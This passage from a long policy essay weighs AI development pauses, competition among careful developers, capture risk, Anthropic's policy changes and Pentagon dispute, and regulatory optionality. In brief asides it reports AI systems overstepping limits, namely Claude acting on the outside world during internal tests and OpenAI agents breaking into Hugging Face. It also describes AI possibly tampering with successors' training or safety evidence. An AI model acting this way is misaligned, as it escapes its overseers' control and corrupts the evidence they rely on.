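Jan Kulveit, a co-author of the paper on gradual disempowerment, objected that Bostrom's calculation ignores much of what living people want. They may want their children to be happy, the world to continue, and their surroundings to remain understandable. A patient can refuse surgery, but a planner choosing when to develop advanced AI would decide for everyone. Another commenter noted that earlier generations reasoning this way would have staked humanity's survival on tiny chances of immortality.

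Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people, and that this view might be one part of a more plausible morality. He pointed out that people care about both their ageing parents and their children, and that these concerns conflict. He also argued that governments spend far more on present citizens than on people who might exist in the distant future. His critics answered that caring less about future people is far from being indifferent to extinction, and that countries plan many decades ahead for nuclear waste and climate change. The critics' case is stronger, because even a modest concern for posterity changes the delays so much.

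The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, was harsher. He thinks readers will conclude that speed is good, while Bostrom can deny recommending a reckless policy because he only worked out what follows from one moral view. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving future generations to a later one. He fears that the paper will encourage people who already want to move fast, such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

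Häggström's complaint has some merit, because Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without limiting the comparison to one moral view. However, Bostrom says that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

Häggström has also criticised arithmetic by Bostrom that points the other way. In a 2016 book, he worried that politicians might take literally Bostrom's estimate that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times a million lives. Most of the value in that estimate comes from future people, who are given no weight in the new calculation.

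He mainly demands informed consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but wants the support of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000.

Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. In his reply to Kulveit, he wrote that an analysis can inform a decision whoever makes it, and that the real decision will probably come from a far from ideal process. Requiring a majority also poses a problem, because people who are dying now never agreed to wait, and many of them would be dead before a majority decided. However, a majority can reverse a refusal later but can't undo a launch that goes wrong. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to require consent before launching superintelligence, though it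 doesn't settle how long to wait.

### Can governments lift a pause?

The case for delay assumes that people can end a pause when they want to. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong, and some would have effects that outlast it. One commenter who supports a pause answered the list almost point by point.

A pause could come too early. If nothing bad happens and people decide it was pointless, they may refuse to pause again when it would be useful. Unheeded warnings could have the same effect if no catastrophe follows. The commenter thought that a pause in 2023 might have been premature but that one in 2026 probably wouldn't be. Even a well-timed pause could reduce trust, though, because people may think it was pointless if it prevents the accident that would have proved it necessary.

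A pause could also stop companies from training larger models while chips and algorithms keep improving. Companies could then make a sudden leap once the pause ends. At the slowest rate of algorithmic progress in Barnett's estimates, threefold a year, a company with 10,000 chips could, after a five-year pause, do a training run that would take about 2.4 million chips today, even without better hardware. Society would have had no practice with the systems in between. In the most extreme version, the pause lasts until people can build superintelligence on ordinary computers, at which point nobody can control it.

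The commenter replied that a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms. That would solve the problem but require stronger enforcement, which Bostrom fears could push the world towards totalitarianism. The commenter pointed out that controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons haven't had that effect, and thought large data centres were no harder to control. This comparison is reassuring for a pause of a few years, but less so for a long one, which would need wider inspections as training became cheaper.

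Bostrom's other concerns are mostly about pauses that fail. Work could move to less cooperative states or secret programmes, and countries could accuse each other of cheating. Rules could create paperwork without reducing the danger. An exemption for national security could shift AI from companies to the military, where there is less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup. The commenter answered that these would be failures to achieve a pause and don't show that speeding up is safer. But anyone choosing a policy has to consider how likely it is to fail and what happens then, and a moratorium that drives development into the military could leave people worse off than no moratorium.

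A pause could also become permanent without anyone planning it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps putting off the cold water. Each time a launch date arrives, people may prefer to wait a little longer. The people in charge may also usually be neither very old nor very ill, so each new group has its own reasons for delay. His models avoid this because the launch happens when the risk reaches a set level. Governments could likewise agree on an acceptable level of risk in advance, but they would need a reliable way to measure the risk.

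The commenter expected a global pause to have no fixed length and to end once there was worldwide agreement to lift it, which could make it very hard to end. If ten powers all had to agree, and each independently had an 80% chance of agreeing in a given year, the chance that all ten would agree that year would be only 11%. If the pause instead expired unless all ten renewed it, a single refusal would end it, perhaps while superintelligence was still dangerous. The rule for ending a pause therefore strongly affects whether it is harder to correct a pause that lasts too long or one that ends too soon.

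Whether a pause is reversible also depends on whose losses count. If governments lifted a ban after 50 years, a civilisation that might last for millions of years would have lost almost nothing. But most people alive today would have died before the ban ended, so for them it would have been permanent.

### A short pause at the end or a halt now?

Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly until AGI exists and then consider a short pause before releasing it widely. He expects safety research to speed up at that point, because researchers could study the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it in their work. The easiest improvements would come first, and progress would then slow.

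In his illustrative scenarios, risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years after AGI arrives, and then at 25% for another year. The first period removes 30% of the risk, and the two together remove about 48%. If research before AGI reduces risk by 5% a year, a 1.3-year delay before AGI would reduce it by only about 6%. Extending the later pause from 1.3 years to 6.3 years, with risk also falling by 5% a year during the extension, would remove less than a quarter of the remaining risk.

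For example, suppose AGI is five years away and the risk is currently 20%. The best pause after it arrives is about nine months, or 1.3 years if the starting risk is 50%. If developers could also choose when AGI arrives, the best plan with a 20% risk would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. This result follows almost directly from the assumed rates of progress, which nobody has measured.

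The comparison with a Mars probe casts doubt on those rates. If researchers can't safely reproduce the conditions in which superintelligence would be dangerous, they may learn much less from having the real system than Bostrom expects. A powerful system could also act on the outside world before its release, as Claude did during Anthropic's internal tests. If the system were capable of taking over, the pause might begin too late.

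An early halt would also be easier to enforce than Bostrom's late pause, during which inspectors might have to search for hidden copies of a dangerous model. But halting early would mean a longer wait and slower safety research.

The late pause seems better if researchers can contain the first AGI and learn quickly from it, and if its developers can resist the pressure to release it. The early halt seems better if any of these is doubtful. A reasonable compromise would be to start preparing now the inspections and legal powers that a halt would require, since both plans depend on governments being able to stop development at short notice.

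Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, because it needs no new enforcement system and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A halt imposed by one government could last longer but might exempt the military. An international ban with strong inspections could avoid that exemption, but would carry a greater risk of becoming permanent. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were nearly level, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle.

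The leading developer can pause only while its lead lasts, which Bostrom puts at a few months. On his assumptions, a lead of three and a half months would be enough to cut the risk by 30%, but halving it would take a lead of more than a year.

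## Should careful developers stay ahead, or should control be shared?

Some people who fear irreversible capture want the most careful developers to get ahead and stay there, because a developer can pause without falling behind only while it leads. Others with the same fear conclude that nobody should hold a decisive lead, however careful they seem.

### The case for a careful leader

OpenAI began with a worry that one company would control advanced AI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop the technology, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Two years later, when Musk wanted control of OpenAI, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever objected. They reminded him that OpenAI was meant to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" and said it should not adopt a structure that would let him become the dictator.

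Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, has become the main example of a developer that says it competes for the sake of safety. Its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* matched levels of AI ability with safeguards. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic promised to pause, regardless of what competitors did, if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

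Anthropic dropped that promise on February 24, 2026. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic still lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs, but no longer promises to adopt them all alone. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

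Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. A single company might also be unable to put some safeguards in place. The research organisation RAND's highest security standard is meant to stop the most capable states from stealing model weights, and RAND considers it "currently not possible".

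Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would continue. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Because each generation of AI can help build the next, he fears that a leader's advantage could grow until nobody can catch up.

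Amodei therefore wants democracies to stop selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them. He thinks China is several years behind in producing such chips in quantity, so withholding them would give democracies time they could use to build AI more carefully. In a later essay, he called for collective action and warned that early policy measures were at least a year behind the technology.

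A careful developer at the frontier may also influence other developers. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, and that California, New York and the European Union have since begun requiring developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. A company with weaker models would probably have had less influence.

### What the argument assumes

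Suppose a careful developer that stays in the race has a probability *p* of building superintelligence first. The risk of a permanent catastrophe is *c* if it wins and *w* if anyone else does. If its presence also speeds up the race, and so adds *s* to the overall risk, staying makes the world safer only if

*p*(*w* − *c*) > *s*.

With *p* = 40%, *w* = 30% and *c* = 20%, staying reduces the risk by 4 percentage points, before counting any effect on the race. If competition leads the developer to cut corners and *c* rises to 27%, the reduction is only 1.2 points. Leaving would then be better if staying also added 2 points of risk by speeding everyone up.

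Anthropic may well be more careful than its rivals, but it is hard to tell by how much. It told City AM, in *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Joe Benton left its safety team in August 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he acknowledges that Anthropic has had no incident as severe as OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, but he thinks this is partly luck.

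Anthropic's policy change is evidence that a developer's carefulness can weaken under pressure. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. In Anthropic's defence, it changed the promise openly and, by its own account, before it faced the choice between pausing and falling behind. An Anthropic board member defended the change as a way to avoid "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But the promise was valuable mainly because it would have applied when Anthropic had strong reasons not to pause, just as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to get free.

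Nobody outside Anthropic can veto such changes. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's published version history lists three more revisions by the end of May 2026. Commercial pressure is also growing. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a $1 trillion public company that is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it, and the company will struggle to pay for its huge computing commitments if it holds back its best products.

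A lead improves safety only if the developer is willing to give some of it up. In the February policy, Anthropic promised to delay a highly capable model until it could make a strong case that the risks were contained, provided it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model. It would stop delaying once it no longer believed its lead was significant. It also promised to delay if all its close competitors had strong safety measures and it had not yet matched them. It made no such promise for a close race in which even one rival lacked those measures, though the temptation to neglect safety may be greatest then.

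That exception is reasonable if the rival is much worse. Suppose launching superintelligence now has a 30% risk of catastrophe, a few months' delay would lower the risk to 21%, and a launch by the rival would have a 40% risk. Delay reduces the overall risk if the rival has less than a 47% chance of launching first, so requiring clear evidence of a lead before delaying is too strict in this example. If the rival's launch would also have a 30% risk, delay would be safer even if the rival would probably launch first. The case against a unilateral pause therefore requires competitors who are considerably more dangerous.

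The argument about China has a similar gap. A two-year national lead gives a company no extra time if its nearest domestic competitor is two months behind. Amodei recognises this and wants a common legal framework for companies within democracies, but he writes that American policymakers have largely rejected even simple measures. Without common rules, companies may use up the whole national lead racing each other.

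The size of the buffer is also uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the best publicly available closed models when its weights were released, so China's shortage of chips has not produced a gap of years between published models. But chips still determine how many copies of a model a country can run, and Amodei fears a state with millions of copies working at once. So export controls could limit China's power even if its best model were nearly as good as America's.

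The hardest of these questions is whether careful developers speed up the race, because no one can observe what would have happened without them. The history is discouraging. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and people who had helped build OpenAI later started Anthropic, Musk's xAI and Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. Some of that talent and money would have gone into AI anyway, but each new company added a competitor for the others to fear. Benton thinks competition pushes all the leading developers to underinvest in safety because falling behind would hurt them too much.

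### When every contender claims to be the careful one

On November 18, 2026, critics ranging from advocates of a pause to supporters of faster development published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a short declaration organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. They accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that the technology could concentrate power. They reject what they call the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

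The signatories include Nate Soares, who wants a halt; the leaders of several groups that campaign for a pause; Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of accelerating AI; and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. They agree that Anthropic's good intentions don't entitle it to this much power, but they would disagree about who should have it instead. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the statement as a challenge to the company's "safety" branding ahead of its stock market listing.

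Their criticism is strongest on accountability. A company that fears concentrated power has a reason to accept outside limits on its own power. The complaint that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is less fair, since the company announced the February change and explained why it made it. The statement also leaves Anthropic's main argument unanswered, because it doesn't address who would lead if Anthropic stopped.

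Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, answers that argument more directly in his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He notes that each American company believes it must get there first because only it will use AI morally, and that people make the same case for the United States against China. He rejects both claims because he thinks none of the companies and neither country is ready to build such AI safely. In the formula above, his view implies that *w* − *c* is small because *c* is very high.

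If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, so even a sincere belief is weak evidence that a company is the most careful. Bengio describes how he once played down the dangers of his own research because he wanted to continue it, and suspects that others are doing the same. Fortune (2026) reported a similar account from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September. He thinks the company's employees understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival will be as responsible.

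Häggström also suspects that Amodei sees himself as a kind of superhero leading humanity to safety, driven more by glory and ambition than by money. Outsiders can't verify that, but the objection doesn't depend on it, because even an entirely selfless leader could overestimate how careful the company was. Outsiders need evidence they can check, such as independent tests, published incident reports, and a record of what the company gave up when safety conflicted with sales.

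### Should safety-minded staff leave?

Bengio urges people who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He thinks safety work there doesn't slow the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, two weeks before the letter, he complained that the companies admit their products could be catastrophic but say they are locked in a race. He notes that Altman and Amodei gave very similar speeches to the Council and thinks neither has acted as if he had a choice.

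But if the most careful employees leave, those who remain will be less careful on average, and fewer people will be able to notice a dangerous project or refuse to help with it. Bengio acknowledges that insiders have much more information and far greater resources than outsiders. Whether leaving helps probably depends on how many people leave together. A company can quickly replace a few researchers, but losing most of its safety staff would slow it down and alert regulators.

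People can also leave without giving up the work. Benton was moving to METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that aims to build AI that doesn't scheme and respects human safety instructions. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. That is about 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter, so LawZero can't yet compete at the frontier. It could still matter if it found safer methods that governments then required everyone to use. But LawZero also considers itself an unusually careful developer, so it too should have to let outsiders check its work, even though it has no shareholders to please.

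### Keeping the strongest models inside

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, reports on systems much more powerful than anything Anthropic or OpenAI had released. More than two dozen sources described a dangerous and widening gap between what AI can do and people's ability to control it. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the options employees were debating: using future frontier models only inside the company, selling narrower products to a limited group of customers, or no longer training more powerful models.

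If a company keeps a model internal, outsiders can't misuse it unless someone steals the weights. But the company then has exclusive access to the strongest AI, which is one route to a takeover. It could use the model to build an even stronger one while the public, competitors and most of the government had nothing comparable. A policy that makes sense for preventing terrorism could therefore increase the risk of a takeover.

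Keeping a model internal doesn't remove the risk from the AI itself either. According to Mills, Anthropic responded that this does not make a model safe. One reason, given in its February policy, is that AI systems used inside a developer might manipulate how their successors are trained, or tamper with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

Internal use would be less dangerous if outsiders knew about it. The February policy requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, which must cover any internal model that does large-scale research with full autonomy. The reports are better than secrecy, but if AI made research ten times as fast, a company could make two and a half to five years of ordinary progress between them. To keep up, an outside body would need continuous access to the company's systems and enough authority to stop a project.

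Narrower products are a partial compromise. For example, a company could let hospitals use a model for drug design but not for hacking. More people would benefit, but only the company would have access to all of the model's abilities. Stopping training avoids creating a stronger system that someone could capture, but the company's existing models would remain. A company that stopped alone would also face the problem Anthropic gives as its reason for dropping its old promise.

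### Publishing the weights

Releasing a model's weights openly is the most direct way to end a company's exclusive control over it. The French developer Mistral told Axios there is a risk in "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

Publishing weights shares less power than it seems to, however, because running many copies still takes many chips. If each copy needs ten chips, a company with a million chips can run 100,000 copies of a published model, while a university with 100 can run ten. The company could still do far more research, surveillance or hacking. Open weights help citizens most with tasks that need only a few copies, such as investigating corruption or checking whether an official AI system gives biased answers.

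Misuse can also require very few copies of a model. One may be enough to guide somebody through making a biological weapon, and nobody can recall the weights once they are published. So publishing models with the most dangerous skills may add more risk of catastrophe than protection against capture. The case for publication is stronger for models that lack those skills, or whose dangers defenders have had time to prepare for. Developers could share the strongest models without publishing the weights, for example by giving vetted researchers, courts and rival political parties access through a service that logs its use.

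### How many developers?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls for both spreading access to the best AI and keeping it in responsible hands. These aims conflict when adding developers makes it more likely that one of them will be careless.

Suppose each developer has the same independent chance of accidentally causing a permanent disaster. Suppose also that the chance of capture is 20% divided by the number of developers, because the others can resist. It is then 20% with one developer, 10% with two and 4% with five. The table gives the chance of at least one of these permanent failures.

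| Number of developers | If each has a 1% chance of disaster | If each has a 5% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 11.8% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 8.7% | 25.7% |
| 10 | 11.4% | 41.3% |

If each developer has a 1% chance of disaster, five developers are safer than one or ten, but if the chance is 5%, the best number is two. Better safety methods therefore make it possible to share control more widely, so people who mainly fear capture also have reason to support technical safety research.

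The table leaves out how competition affects carefulness. If going from two developers to five also raised each one's chance of disaster from 1% to 3%, the total risk would rise from 11.8% to about 17.6%. The table's figures also depend on the developers opposing one another. If they all relied on the same government or chip supplier, one group might be able to capture several at once.

Amodei warns that even if several rival states had equally strong AI and none could defeat the others, each could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to defend themselves. A balance between states prevents one ruler from controlling the world, but it may leave every country with a ruler whom nobody can remove, so dividing control within each country is a separate task.

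### An international project

Governments could instead build the most powerful AI together and forbid anyone else to build it. One project would have fewer chances of an accident than ten, and its members wouldn't need to race each other. But anyone who seized control of the project would have no rival with equally powerful AI.

Voting rules could make it harder for one leader to use a shared project to seize power. Suppose five governments run the project, and each independently has a 20% chance of coming under a leader who would use it that way. If any three governments can direct the project, the chance that such leaders get control is about 6%, compared with 20% for a project run by one government. Requiring all five to agree would lower the chance to about 0.03%, but any one of them could then block a useful decision, including one to correct a mistake. The protection would be much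 weaker if the governments were close allies with similar politics, or if one of them hosted the data centres and could seize them.

The main difficulty is getting states to join. Bengio recalls that in 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to place atomic weapons under international control. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs once an inspection system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The plan failed within a year. States with unequal AI capabilities would face the same dispute over who gives up an advantage first, and the leader would have little reason to share if it expected to win.

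But neither the leader nor its rivals can be sure who will win. An agreement might be easiest to reach while this uncertainty lasts, since each side would be trading a chance of total victory for protection against permanent defeat. A government that believed its developers were two months from a decisive lead would find that trade much less attractive.

### Who limits the government?

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Pentagon's new name) is about who should decide what the state may do with AI. Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026, War Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to add "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Amodei three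 days to accept similar terms.

Anthropic refused. The following week, Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and the department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

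Hegseth made his demand on the same day that Anthropic's new scaling policy took effect. That week, the company dropped a safety promise that might have made it fall behind its competitors, but it also refused to give up two limits even though this put its government business at risk. Its record under pressure is therefore mixed, and the policy change alone doesn't show that Anthropic always gives way.

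Both sides can appeal to the danger of capture. One side can point out that a company's chief executive, unlike an elected government, does not answer to voters and courts, and that a supplier able to alter the AI an army relied on would have power over that army. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that the court's majority accepted Anthropic's ability to influence its models as a security risk. The other side can point out that if AI replaces soldiers and police who might refuse a bad order, limits on its use may have to provide that check instead.

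The phrase "any lawful use" offers little protection where the law has not caught up with AI. For example, Amodei says the US government could probably record everything people say in public without violating the constitution. AI could let officials sort through the recordings, which was impossible before, and work out the loyalties of most citizens.

A company's terms are also a weak restraint when there are other suppliers. If each of five suppliers independently has a 70% chance of refusing a dangerous request, the chance that all five refuse is about 17%. Having several developers makes it harder for one company to capture the government, but it also helps the government find a company that will do what it wants. A sole supplier's refusal would be much more effective, but its own power would be much more alarming.

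A law would avoid this problem by applying to every supplier and to the government itself. Amodei supports a firm ban on using AI for domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He thinks autonomous weapons have legitimate uses but fears that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests oversight by branches of government other than the executive. For example, Congress could require officers from separate chains of command to approve any use of these weapons inside the country.

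Companies need limits too. Amodei lists them as a threat, though below the Chinese Communist Party, democratic governments and undemocratic states with large data centres. He suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware in private or let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability. In its February policy, Anthropic recommends that, once AI can dramatically speed up research, developers have controls that even their chief executives can't get around. But it presents these controls as measures for the whole industry, which it won't promise to adopt alone. For itself, it plans to keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour. That would help against a rogue employee, but less against executives who controlled both the records and the AI.

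Legal limits don't give more people control of dangerous AI, which is their main advantage over open weights or more developers. Their weakness is that somebody has to enforce them against the people who command the AI. Courts can do that as long as officials and soldiers carry out their rulings, so the limits need to be in force before AI replaces those officials and soldiers.

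## What can governments do now to keep later choices open?

Governments that wait for clear proof of danger before preparing may lack the experts, information and legal powers to respond. They can prepare now without deciding how strict to be. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments regulate lightly for now but spend heavily on being able to regulate well later. Winter and Bullock both work at LawAI, an organisation that studies law and AI.

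### Radical optionality

The strategy rests on four assumptions. First, AI might change the world within ten years at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Second, nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it. Third, governments will have to oversee it to some degree because it will have military uses. Fourth, building the institutions for that oversight takes years. The fourth matters most for timing, because a government that could hire experts and write good rules within a month could safely wait until it needed them.

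Many of the proposed policies would give governments more information. Transparency laws make developers publish their safety plans, while reporting rules make them send more sensitive details to a government agency in confidence. Auditors would check whether the plans are adequate and whether developers follow them. Employees could warn the government of a serious danger without risking their jobs, even if their employer had broken no law. Winter and Bullock cite Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Releasing such a model without warning would probably have been legal but could have done a lot of harm.

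Governments could also prepare to act on what they learn by testing models themselves, setting security standards for model weights, and recruiting more experts than they currently need. These experts might include a reserve of private-company employees whom governments could call on in an emergency. Britain's AI Security Institute gets about ten times as much money as its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even Britain's funding is far too low.

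Governments can also write legal definitions that officials can update. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, legislators would have had to pass another one to lower the limit, while an agency with the power to change it could have done so fairly quickly.

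Winter and Bullock claim that these measures would have a negligible effect on innovation. The claim is convincing for reporting. The Biden administration proposed a rule, later abandoned, that would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes, but no AI company objected to the basic idea. The claim is weaker for security, because RAND thinks nobody can yet meet its highest standard. Voluntary standards may therefore be inadequate even if they are cheap to meet, and standards strict enough to be adequate may be expensive.

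The strategy is "radical" because of how much its proponents would spend on it. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being useless, a 5% chance of making the arrival of such important AI go better easily justifies the money. But that reasoning would justify almost any harmless measure, so it doesn't help a government decide which ones should get its expert staff and legislators' time, which are limited even if money isn't.

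### Barnett's larger programme

A government that followed this advice would be well informed about its own developers, but might still be unable to join a worldwide halt, because no country could check whether the others were complying. Barnett, who listed the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, also wants to keep a worldwide halt possible, so his programme starts with hardware.

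Governments could find out who has AI chips, at home and abroad, and crack down on smuggling. They could require new chips to run only after confirming their location, using a mechanism that owners can't switch off. They could also discourage direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead. Export controls on chipmaking equipment would keep production in a few places, where inspectors could count the chips as they left the factory.

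Governments would also pay for research on monitoring. Inspectors need a reliable way to tell whether chips are training a new model or only running an old one, even if a state tries to defeat it. So far, researchers have little more than prototypes. Barnett suggests that governments could station inspectors permanently at AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. The United States and China would also begin telling each other where their main data centres are and what their AI can do, to build enough trust for inspections later.

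Winter and Bullock think an international ban on advanced AI would be bad policy and has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. They put more emphasis on sharing information among allies. Barnett agrees that leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today, but a serious accident could change their minds. If millions of chips had gone to unknown buyers by then, nobody could enforce a ban even if leaders wanted one.

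Barnett describes the present cost of his programme as relatively small, but the programme would also make it harder to prevent capture. To prevent it, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading chip production and data centres more widely. If nearly everyone rented chips from five companies, whoever controlled those companies could cut off everyone else. Governments could reduce this danger by letting many independent owners keep their chips at the same monitored sites and by using inspectors from several countries.

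Neither programme would stop the changes that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse. Governments would not yet limit research or training, so algorithms would keep improving and a company could train a catastrophically dangerous model. As training came to need fewer chips, inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller clusters, so even with these preparations, a halt would become harder to enforce the longer governments waited.

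### The case for waiting to regulate

Option theory can also be used to argue against passing new rules. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart 2025), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, borrows the idea of a "real option" from finance. A company has a real option if it can invest later but doesn't have to. Regulators who haven't yet acted are in a similar position, because they can still choose a rule once they know more. On this view, a new rule has to do enough good to make up for the flexibility regulators lose by adopting it.

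This argument is the same as the one about the dam, except that the irreversible step is the regulation. Pindyck made a similar point about the cost of pollution controls. Rinehart adds that American officials could still act while they waited. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and officials can also use consumer protection law and order product recalls.

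The history of technology regulation gives this view some support. In 1992, the United States passed a law on home audio recording, and personal computers soon made the law mostly obsolete. Winter and Bullock cite this example themselves and agree that it is hard to change course after choosing a way to regulate.

But waiting helps only if regulators learn something in the meantime and can still act on it. Rinehart thinks detection is more important than prevention for existential risks. Regulators can't detect a dangerous ability in a model that a company uses only internally unless somebody tells them about it, so his argument is a good reason to require reports now. Detection is also of little use if it comes too late, because regulators can't recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded the way they can recall a dangerous car.

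Gibson and Tang, at the Harvard Kennedy School, use the same theory to reach a more cautious conclusion. They treat regulation as an investment that governments can delay, expand, revise or abandon. Because AI might do near-existential harm, they think policymakers should err on the side of caution, then keep monitoring the evidence and be willing to reconsider their decisions.

| Approach | Choices it keeps open | Choices it may lose |
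|---|---|---|
| Winter and Bullock | Regulating domestic developers well at short notice, or leaving them mostly alone | A halt that rival states can verify, if chips spread too widely first |
| Barnett | A slowdown or halt that rival states can verify | Spreading chips and chip production widely to guard against capture |
| Rinehart | Writing rules once the problems are better understood | Any response that takes years to prepare or needs information that only developers have |

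### How long laws last

How easily governments can revise a rule is partly an empirical question. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 US state policies put to close referendums since 1900. He compared policies that passed with policies that failed, using votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Such votes could easily have gone the other way, so the two groups should otherwise be similar, and later differences between them are probably due to the result of the vote.

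A hundred years after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Most of the failed policies that eventually became law did so within the first few decades. Smaller samples of laws from Congress and referendums in other countries show a similar pattern.

Policies most likely persist because people stop paying attention after the vote. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that passing a policy increases support for it. Policies that affected more people directly, or got more news coverage before the vote, were less persistent.

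These results support Rinehart's fear that a bad rule could last for decades, but they also show that a decision not to act can last just as long. More than 60% of the policies that narrowly failed were still not in force a century later. The owners of the dam are sure to reconsider in the second period, but legislators who reject an AI rule to wait for better evidence may never return to it, so rejecting the rule preserves less choice than it seems to.

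AI laws may be less persistent than most, because AI affects many people and is constantly in the news. But a law can also long outlast its usefulness, as the $100 million limit in SB 1047 might have. People who want rules to adapt therefore have to worry about rules becoming outdated as well as being repealed.

Laws that prevent regulation can persist too. In 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on most state regulation of AI from a budget bill. As first proposed, the ban would have lasted ten years, with no federal rules to replace the state ones. Winter and Bullock point out that only 27 bills became law in 2023, so Congress would have been unlikely to lift the ban early or pass its own rules soon. They argue that Congress should override state laws only after it has decided how to deal with the same problem.

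### Rules that are easier to undo

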